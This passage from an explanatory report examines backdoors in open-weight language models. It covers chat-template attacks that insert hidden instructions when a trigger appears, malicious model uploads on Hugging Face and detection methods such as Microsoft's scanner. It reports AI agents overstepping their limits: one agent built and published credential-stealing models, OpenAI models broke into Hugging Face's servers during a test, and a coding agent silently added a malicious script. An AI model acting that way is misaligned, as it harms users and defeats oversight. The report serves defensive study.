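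A model's other files can also be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. GGUF, the format that most compressed copies use, packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file, so a user who downloads a volunteer's compressed weights normally gets the volunteer's template too. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

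### How a template can steer an unaltered model

A language model takes one continuous text as input. Before each reply, the chat template assembles that text from the conversation and marks which parts came from the user, the model and the developer. The template is a program, so it can contain conditions. For example, a legitimate template might add a list of tools only when the model has tools to use.

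An attacker can add another condition. Suppose the dental firm's model has its original weights, but its template checks whether a patient's message mentions the small insurer. If it does, the template inserts an instruction to say the check-up can wait another year. The model follows this as it would an instruction from the practice. The receptionist sees the patient's message and the reply but not the inserted line, because the chat window doesn't show the full text the template assembles for the model.

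Let T(m) stand for the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, T′(m) for the text from the altered template, and p for the attacker's instruction. Fogel and colleagues define the attack like this, where the plus sign means that p comes first:

- T′(m) = T(m) for an ordinary conversation
- T′(m) = p + T(m) when the trigger is present

A model with a backdoor in its weights behaves only approximately like a clean one on ordinary input. A model with only its chat template altered behaves exactly like the clean one on such input, because the same weights receive the same text. No benchmark could reveal the change unless it happened to include the trigger. However, a person can read a template, which may run to a few hundred lines, unlike a backdoor in billions of weights.

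The attack resembles prompt injection because the attacker supplies an instruction in words. But the template runs before every reply, so starting a new conversation doesn't remove the instruction, and anyone who copies the file also copies the backdoor. The attack is model hijacking in the broad sense, because the attacker has changed the model that people receive.

### How well altered templates work

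Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions with plausible errors. They asked each model 500 questions under each of four conditions, using the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase. Comparing the four conditions shows whether the altered template caused the errors or the trigger phrase alone would have caused them.

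Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template without the trigger, or the trigger without the altered template, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The models differed a great deal, as these examples show:

| Model | Weights | Correct with original template | Correct with altered template and trigger |
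|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The largest Llama model got one question in 500 right because it followed the hidden instruction almost perfectly, not because it had lost its knowledge. Fogel and colleagues found that the attack tended to work better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, though they say they have not shown that one causes the other. If following instructions more faithfully does make models more vulnerable, developers can't expect better models to solve the problem, because instruction-following is part of what they are trying to improve.

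The errors were also hard to notice. One model correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, but its answer changed to a medical doctor when the trigger was present.

In another experiment, the altered template made models include a web address the attacker chose. They included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, and less often when they were told to disguise it. They never included it unless both the trigger and the altered template were present. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests with three models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model and produce its replies. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average, which makes sense because every engine gave the model the same altered text.

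#### Agents

The results for agents were less uniform. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attempts on Qwen3-8B, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning before it acted. It didn't recognise the attack and refuse.

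On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B used the attacker's tool in 33.5% of triggered cases, and the Mistral model did so in 83%. GPT-OSS-20B also chose that tool in 17.2% of cases with the original template and no trigger, so the attack accounts for about half of its 33.5%.

Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. One defence, a warning added to the prompt, cut the Mistral model's rate from 83% to 36.2%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks, which makes the defence impractical. The others hardly helped, because they were built to stop instructions that arrive in e-mails, web pages or tool output, and an altered template delivers its instruction by a different route.

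The team also tried the attack on two existing agent programs. A shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual. The card was fictitious and the shop was a copy on the team's own machine. In five triggered trials with a programming agent, the model added a malicious script to the web application it was building and did not mention it. The trials were few, but nothing similar happened in the eight without the trigger.

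#### The response of the hub

Hugging Face uses several scanners to check uploads for known malware and for dangerous code in model files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered chat templates and later removed them. They published the result for one model, whose completed scan raised no warning. An altered template can pass such checks because it contains no malware, only an ordinary conditional statement and instructions for the model.

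They reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company decided it was not a vulnerability in its system, but said it would consider the issue in future versions of the site. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

The template uses its format as designed, and the user chose the file, but LM Studio's answer depends on users knowing that the template exists and being able to tell a malicious condition from a harmless one. A hub is in a better position to check templates. The 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different ones, few enough for a small team to read.

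### The scan of November 2026

Seventeen months after that exchange, a researcher found altered templates being used against real people. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories (pages containing a model's files) on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

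The five malicious models amount to about 1.5 per million repositories. All five were GGUF files, however, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained such files. Among those, the rate was about 22 per million. Both rates are low, but they may not reflect a user's actual risk, because someone who picks a model from search results does not pick at random.

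One account published two models that carried a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads of the two models. Their altered chat templates made them begin every answer with a command that started the trojan if the user ran it. The trojan could steal passwords saved in the browser, watch the screen and webcam, and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

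The attacker had uploaded both models with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November, so an inspection earlier that week would have found nothing wrong. The same account had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected model releases, presumably to fill them later.

The other account's three models, with 482 downloads in total, targeted agents. When a very common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

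Nothing happened to people who merely loaded one of the five models. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and Düzgün writes that fewer people may have been affected. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found an exact copy of one of the files on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads.

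All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests. People who want such a model expect it to differ from the developer's original and to come from someone else, so they can't treat either fact as a sign of tampering. They also can't compare it with an official version, because the developer doesn't offer an uncensored one.

Safetensors would have prevented only part of this. Its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the weights it lists, so the trojan could not have been in the same file as the weights. But safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and Düzgün notes that an attacker could alter those in the same way.

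### Fake models that run code

A larger campaign a few weeks earlier used no templates. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. Starting in September 2026, the attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted owners of servers with the powerful chips that AI models need.

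If the owner allowed the model's own code to run, that code started before any weights loaded. It installed a cryptocurrency miner on the server for the attacker, and some versions also opened the server to remote control. The most popular repository contained no model and had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag it.

Together, the repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, about 13 times as many as the five models in the November scan. Pluto Security warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infection, but there is some evidence that this campaign did damage. The attacker's main cryptocurrency account received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

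Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts the researchers reported. 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy from another account was still available.

#### An agent that published malware

In November, the security company JFrog reported with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models in an attack campaign. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

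According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent's account published a fake version of Meta's Llama on 24 November that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran its code. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested it on its own machine, and the program posted the agent's access key and database password on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published another fake model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

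The fake Llama could run its code through two pickle files, a settings file that called Python files, or a chat template written to break out of the program processing it. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block the pickle files by default. The settings file needed the user's permission to run the model's code. The Transformers library confines chat templates so that they can't run commands on the computer, but some other programs do not.

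Confining a template this way would not have stopped the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested. Their template added a few sentences to the model's input, as templates normally do, and did nothing to take over the computer.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face itself through a malicious dataset. The dataset's settings made the company's servers disclose some of their own files and later run the models' commands. The models then used the credentials they found to reach other internal systems.

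Hugging Face first said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. On 27 July, it published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company listed its customers' models as unaffected. The intruder had gained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

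*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against overstating these findings. The lack of a harmful software release does not mean the intruder couldn't have made one. The assurance about models comes from the company that was breached, and noze noted that no independent investigator had confirmed it.

However, there is another reason to think the hub's models are sound. OpenAI says its own models broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and altering someone's language model would not have helped them solve it. The customer data they reached consisted of five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

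### What these counts leave out

The five models in the November scan are an incomplete count of the malicious models on Hugging Face. A scan on one day misses anything the hub has already removed, such as JFrog's 13 repositories, which disappeared two days earlier, or the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer reported in May. It also finds only what its author designed it to recognise. Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for foreign data in GGUF files. An attacker who knew its rules might write a template that evades them.

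The scan provides almost no evidence about whether any models had altered weights, because it read the templates without running the models. It would still have reported five malicious models if someone had uploaded a thousand copies of BadSeek with their original templates.

None of these accounts, the latest dated 2 December 2026, describes a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The claim about DeepSeek R1 comes closest but is unconfirmed. Attackers may prefer malware, which benefits them sooner. They may also have planted backdoors that nobody has noticed, since the hub's scanners check files for dangerous code but do not test how a model behaves.

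The second possibility is hard to dismiss because researchers uncovered some of these campaigns through evidence the attackers left behind. Pluto Security found the fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. JFrog could identify the agent because it had stolen and published its own keys. Those attackers needed working code, a place to send what they stole and an account to receive the money. Each of these can leave a trace, and a backdoor that makes a model recommend one insurer needs none of them.

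## How a backdoored model differs from compromised software

Attackers put backdoors into ordinary software long before anyone shared language models, and security teams have methods for finding and removing them. Two well-documented cases show how those methods work and which would help against a model with altered weights.

### Two backdoors in software

xz-utils is a free package for compressing files that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a programmer, noticed that remote logins to machines running a development version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz-utils, compared with 0.3 seconds without it. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced both symptoms to a backdoor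 in the package. It diverted part of the procedure that checks a user's login key into the attacker's code, probably to let an outsider in.

The malicious versions came from a maintainer known as Jia Tan. According to Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, the attack took about two years of social engineering to win the trust of the people who ran the project. Few Linux distributions had adopted the new versions when Freund found the backdoor, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions.

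The attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, got much further. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service began breaking into the company's network in September 2019. It rehearsed with test code, then began adding a backdoor to Orion in February 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the intruders chose a smaller number of them to spy on. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, malware on a SolarWinds server inserted the backdoor by waiting for the company to build Orion and swapping one source file during the build.

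The security company FireEye uncovered the attack because it was one of the victims. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the first sign was an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation, which eventually led to a server running Orion. Mandia recalled in an interview with the radio station KTTZ that they could find nothing wrong with the server at first. FireEye's analysts then took apart the whole update, which contained over 18,000 files and 4,000 programs, and converted it into millions of lines of readable code. They found the backdoor and told SolarWinds on 12 December, more than eight months after SolarWinds had signed the malicious file.

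Nobody found either backdoor with a virus scanner or a signature check. Freund noticed a side effect, and FireEye noticed the intruder.

### Readable instructions and unreadable weights

Once FireEye's analysts had found the backdoor, they could say exactly where it was and what it did. Their report, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), identifies the section of the program that contained the backdoor and the unrelated routine that started it. It lists the commands the backdoor accepted, including those to transfer files, run programs and restart the machine.

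Both software backdoors were conditional, as backdoors in models usually are. The Orion backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. The xz-utils backdoor ran only on certain Linux systems. But a condition in a program is an instruction, so an analyst who finds it can work out what it tests for. Freund published a list of the conditions he had observed for xz-utils.

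Model weights contain no line of code that states a backdoor's rule. In one of Tanveer's experiments, changing roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, an open-weight model, made it produce a chosen word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. An analyst with a complete list of the changes could see how much each weight had changed, but could not read the trigger or the chosen word from the list.

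Freund's method would also be hard to apply to a language model. He recorded which instructions the login program ran with the backdoor active and inactive, then looked for where the two records diverged. A language model does nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input of a given length, and only the numbers differ. An analyst could record every step of a triggered answer and find no branch that belongs to the backdoor. Wen and colleagues did find signs of a trigger inside their backdoored model, but they had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for.

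The xz-utils backdoor was discovered because it slowed down SSH logins. A backdoor made by changing the values of some of a model's weights would not cause a similar delay, because the number of weights stays the same.

Tanveer compares the two years behind the xz-utils attack with the 332 seconds of computing it took to alter Phi-2, and calls the comparison illustrative. It makes model attacks look easier than they are, because the 332 seconds covers only altering a model in a researcher's hands, while the two years includes getting malicious code into official releases of a package used worldwide.

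### Commands and answers

A malicious program gives instructions that the computer's processor carries out. SUNBURST contacted the attackers' servers, received commands and carried them out inside the victim's network. The attackers could decide what to do with each victim after seeing who had installed the update.

A malicious model acts through its answers and what people or other programs do with them. It can't connect to the attacker by itself to get new instructions, so the attacker has to put them in text the model will process, such as an e-mail. This control is clumsier than SUNBURST's, but it leaves less evidence for investigators because the model can give misleading answers without connecting to anything.

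Defenders were able to disable SUNBURST because it needed a connection. FireEye found a feature in its code that could stop it from running, and worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to use it as a kill switch. Nobody could switch off a backdoor in downloaded weights this way. But if the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once.

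Ordinary software can also do harm through its output alone. A tampered accounting program might print the wrong bank details on an invoice, and the customer would lose money only when somebody paid it. The dental model's misleading letters do harm in much the same way. So the contrast between harm done on the processor and harm done through answers is partly a contrast between two types of attack, both of which can occur in software.

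### Patching and replacement

When programmers know where malicious code is, they can remove it without changing the rest of the program. SolarWinds released a corrected version of Orion that did the same job as before. Repairing one component can also fix the programs that depend on it. The xz-utils backdoor targeted a login program that contained no malicious code but, on some Linux distributions, indirectly loaded part of xz-utils. Replacing xz-utils would remove the threat to both the package and the login program.

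A backdoored model has no known place to patch, so its owner may have to retrain or replace it. How hard that is depends on how the backdoor got there. If the dental software firm downloaded a tampered copy, it can get the genuine original, much as it would reinstall a program. But the firm has since fine-tuned the copy, which mixed its own training with the attacker's changes in one set of numbers, so it would have to fine-tune the original from the beginning. If the attacker had instead poisoned the original developer's training data, there might be no clean version to go back to.

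Removing a backdoor doesn't undo the harm it has done. Mandia told Congress that the kill switch did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. The clean-up is worse in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario of a backdoored programming agent, where companies and the government end up rewriting years of software because they can't tell which of the agent's code is safe.

### What a checksum and a signature prove

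A virus scanner may catch a model file that runs code when someone loads it, but a model with altered weights can pass the same scan and still misbehave in use.

Checksums and signatures, by contrast, can reveal any change to a file, even to a single weight. Suppose the engineer at the dental software firm downloads a chat model and finds a checksum on its page, a short value that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or 16 gigabytes of weights. If anyone changes the file, the result will almost certainly be different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value.

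She runs the calculation on her copy and gets the same 64 characters. This proves that her file is identical to the one used to calculate the published value, but not who calculated it. An impostor who uploads an altered model can post that model's checksum on the page, and her copy will match. As Tanveer notes, a checksum is evidence of origin only if she has a reliable way of knowing where the checksum came from.

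A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer uses a secret key to sign the file's checksum, and the engineer checks the result with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, somebody with the secret key approved this exact file. She still needs to be sure that the public key really belongs to the developer. Assuming it does, and that she takes the checksum from the model's page, the two checks give these results:

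| What happened | Does the checksum match? | Is the signature valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after the developer published the checksum | No | No |
| An impostor published an altered model with its own checksum | Yes | No |
| A thief signed an altered model with the developer's stolen key | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model | Yes | Yes |

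Neither check involves running the model, so neither can show how it behaves. If the backdoor was already in the model when the developer signed it, both checks give the same result as they would for a sound model.

The same limit applies to software. Attackers changed SolarWinds' product before the company signed it, so SolarWinds signed several malicious updates between March and May 2020 and offered them on its own website. In the xz-utils case, the attacker was entitled to sign releases. In a statement reproduced by Solar Designer (2024), Lasse Collin, the project's other maintainer, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the malicious releases. A user who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the release came from Jia Tan.

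Signatures became more useful after the backdoors were discovered. Collin could assure users that he had made every release that carried his signature. FireEye published the signing date and the serial number of the certificate used to sign the malicious Orion file, which helped customers identify it. A signature on a backdoored model would help its developer find the affected copies.

Models pose a further problem if the engineer compresses the file after checking it, because she then runs weights that nobody has signed. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when compressed by a widely used method. The engineer could produce the harmful version by compressing the model herself with untampered tools.

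TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend checksums and signatures for models, along with initial and periodic performance tests. Unlike checksums and signatures, these tests examine the model's behaviour, though an ordinary test will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Thompson's compiler

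The contrast between readable code and unreadable weights is less sharp than it seems, because programmers write source code but the processor runs machine code, which is much harder for people to follow. A program called a compiler translates the source code into machine code.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. He changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it would insert both changes into the new compiler. He could then delete both changes from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a compiler with a backdoor, which produced a login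 program with a backdoor.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who uses untrusted code. He also described a compiler that retains knowledge no longer written in its source, and called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. Such a compiler resembles a model because the behaviour of both is in the finished product, not in anything a reviewer would normally read.

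Thompson's compiler attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, according to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that reconstructs it from his files. As with xz-utils, a side effect exposed the attack. Thompson had arranged for another Unix group to obtain the compiler, and the group noticed that something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

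Both of the recent cases used a simpler form of the same gap. Part of the xz-utils backdoor was in the release files but not in the project's public source code, and the SolarWinds attackers replaced a source file in the company's Orion software only during the build. A reviewer who read every line of the official source would have missed that part of the xz-utils backdoor and all of the SolarWinds one. Banerjee and Aarne write that security tools can flag changes to code but not poisoned training data, but no tool flagged the change to Orion for most of 2020.

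Compiled code is easier to inspect than model weights because each machine instruction has a defined effect, and analysts have tools that translate machine code into a readable form. FireEye found the SUNBURST backdoor by analyzing SolarWinds' compiled software, without relying on its source code. The work took specialists most companies don't have, but it showed definitively that the software had been compromised.

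### Comparison with a trusted copy

Since Thompson's lecture, programmers have found a defence that doesn't require anyone to read machine code. research!rsc explains the method. An investigator who suspects compiler A and has its source code translates that source with an unrelated compiler, B, to make compiler C. If A has no backdoor, A and C should do the same job, even though their machine code differs. She then translates the same source with A and again with C. The two results should be identical, bit for bit. If A adds hidden code, they will differ, unless B contains the same backdoor.

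The equivalent check for a model would be to retrain it from the same data with independent tools and compare the weights. This is rarely possible, because developers seldom publish all their data and training a large model is very expensive. Randomness in training can also make two untampered runs produce different weights. If a backdoor came from poisoned data, even an exact repetition would reproduce it. Training data are in some ways a model's source code, but a person can read them and still not know what the model will learn.

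An engineer who has a trusted copy of a model can use a program to find every weight that differs in a suspect copy. Software developers can likewise compare a release with its public source, though according to research!rsc almost nobody does. A difference in code is usually more informative than a difference in weights, which shows that someone changed the model but not what the change is for. Freund, for example, could point to a line that was in the xz-utils release but missing from the source, and follow what it did.

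### Isolation and limited permissions

Some defences don't depend on understanding the suspect component. SUNBURST had to reach the attackers' servers to receive commands, so a customer could have blocked those commands by cutting off Orion's internet access. The same restriction would have stopped Haryati and Zychlinski's altered agent from sending out its secret. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted part of a system and designing the rest of the system so that an attacker who controls the model's answers can do little damage.

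Running a model without internet access or tools helps less when the output itself is harmful. The dental model would still write the misleading letter, and the accounting program would still print the wrong bank details. To prevent the harm, someone has to check the output against another source before acting on it.

### Inherited risks and new methods

Vassilev and colleagues write that AI is software and inherits many weaknesses of the software supply chain, such as reliance on other people's components. In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, argues that AI also raises challenges that "traditional security measures alone cannot address".

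These views are compatible. The coalition's claim depends on the word "alone", and Vassilev and colleagues also write that finding a poisoned model will take new approaches. They recommend managing AI supply chains with existing software practices, plus additional measures for models and data. The attacks that researchers found on model hubs in 2026 mostly used malicious code and altered chat templates, which people can find by inspecting files. That favours starting with the established methods when a firm's budget is limited. But those methods would not have revealed altered weights, so the findings are a weak reason to ignore that threat.

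A backdoored model differs from compromised software mostly in degree. Software can also wait for a trigger, carry a valid signature, differ from the source that reviewers read and do harm through its output. But an analyst who finds malicious code can work out what it does from its instructions, and nobody can yet do the same with a set of weights. This is a difference in kind, and it largely explains why models are hard to patch. Vassilev and colleagues write that people may be unable to audit weights in the way that they can "often" audit open-source software. The word "often" allows for programs that also resist inspection.

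Better tools might narrow the gap. Researchers are trying to identify the parts of a network that carry a backdoor, and if they succeed, reading weights could become more like reading machine code, which is slow and specialised but possible. However, Vassilev and colleagues describe theoretical work by Goldwasser and others on mathematically undetectable backdoors, though they don't yet treat these as a practical threat. If such backdoors became practical, inspecting a finished model could not rule them out, and Vassilev and colleagues write that it would matter more to stop insiders from planting them.

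## Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

The dental software firm has its model's weights and can run the model as often as it likes, but it has neither the training data nor a record of what others did to the file. Researchers have tried four ways to find a backdoor with only this access: testing the model's behaviour, working backwards to the trigger, inspecting the numbers inside the model while it runs, and comparing its weights with a trusted copy.

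### Behavioural testing

Testing a model by sending inputs and reading its answers doesn't require the weights, so it also works on a model that a company hosts. It fails if no test input contains the trigger, and random prompts almost never contain a rare one.

The odds of finding a trigger are somewhat better than they would be if only the exact phrase worked, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker had not used in training could also set off backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a trigger phrase on three families of models. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single fragment set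 off the backdoor about half the time. Another family responded much less, and the team saw no clear link with model size.

The tester still has to come close to the trigger and then recognise the result as wrong. Banerjee and Aarne add that a model capable of scheming could hide its aims from evaluators, which would make even a well-targeted test unreliable.

### Trigger reconstruction

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, an investigator can search for it. The best-known early method is *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang and colleagues, which works on image classifiers. For each category t that the classifier can choose, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier answer t whatever the picture shows. It minimises

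Σₓ loss(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

Here x′ is the picture x with the patch on it, and the loss is small when the classifier f outputs t. The mask m marks which pixels the patch covers, |m| is its size, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

Making a clean classifier label every picture a "speed limit" sign takes a large patch. If an attacker has trained the classifier to give that label to any picture containing a small sticker, a much smaller patch is enough. The detection program searches for the smallest patch that works for each category and flags any category whose patch is abnormally small.

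The method needs the weights, some clean pictures and a lot of computing. It assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, so it can miss one that alters the whole picture, such as a photo filter. It can also be slow. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one object detector, a model that locates things in a picture, while a purpose-built scanner took a few hundred seconds.

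#### From pictures to text

A program searching for a trigger can't change a word slightly and check whether the result improves, as it can with a pixel. PICCOLO, a scanner for text models that Reese and colleagues describe, therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities gradually until some words stand out, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

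PICCOLO reports an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models, about half of them with backdoors. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

Backdoors are harder to detect in models that write text because these models have no short list of possible answers to try one by one. There are also too many possible triggers to test them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

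BAIT, a scanner from a team that included Purdue University researchers, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, then given the sentence's first token, it tends to assign each following token an unusually high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for such a chain. On 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods the team had adapted. BAIT can't find a backdoor whose output varies.

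### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft reduced the search in another way, by getting the model to reveal parts of its own training data. Language models memorise some of what they train on, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model picks its words.
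2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds those ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that the team had seen when a trigger was present. For a candidate x, it is the average over several test prompts p of

γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)

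and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others, and backdoored models tended to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the output is, which drops when the model is about to give a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model still is to give its ordinary answer. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

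Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The backdoors made 41 of the models repeat a fixed hostile sentence and the other six write insecure code.

| Model | Weights | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
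| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models by others | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner missed 12% of the fixed-sentence backdoors and one of the six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, the scanner would wrongly flag about 30,000 models on a hub with three million.

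The team also ran BAIT on its own fixed-sentence models. BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. Scanners tend to do worse on other teams' models than on those made by the scanners' own developers.

Microsoft's results probably overstate how well its scanner works, too. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and the same reply, so they are closer to one backdoor in many models than to 41 different backdoors. Half of the examples used to fine-tune Microsoft's own fixed-sentence models were poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues needed to poison only 0.00016% of a large model's training data. A model trained on a higher proportion of poisoned examples is more likely to memorise them. Step 4 also used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so someone scanning an unknown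 model would have to guess which test to use, or run many, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and has not been tried on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

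#### Tests of the memorisation idea

Later experiments give two reasons to doubt that every backdoored model will reveal its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about a subject rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it. Their scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

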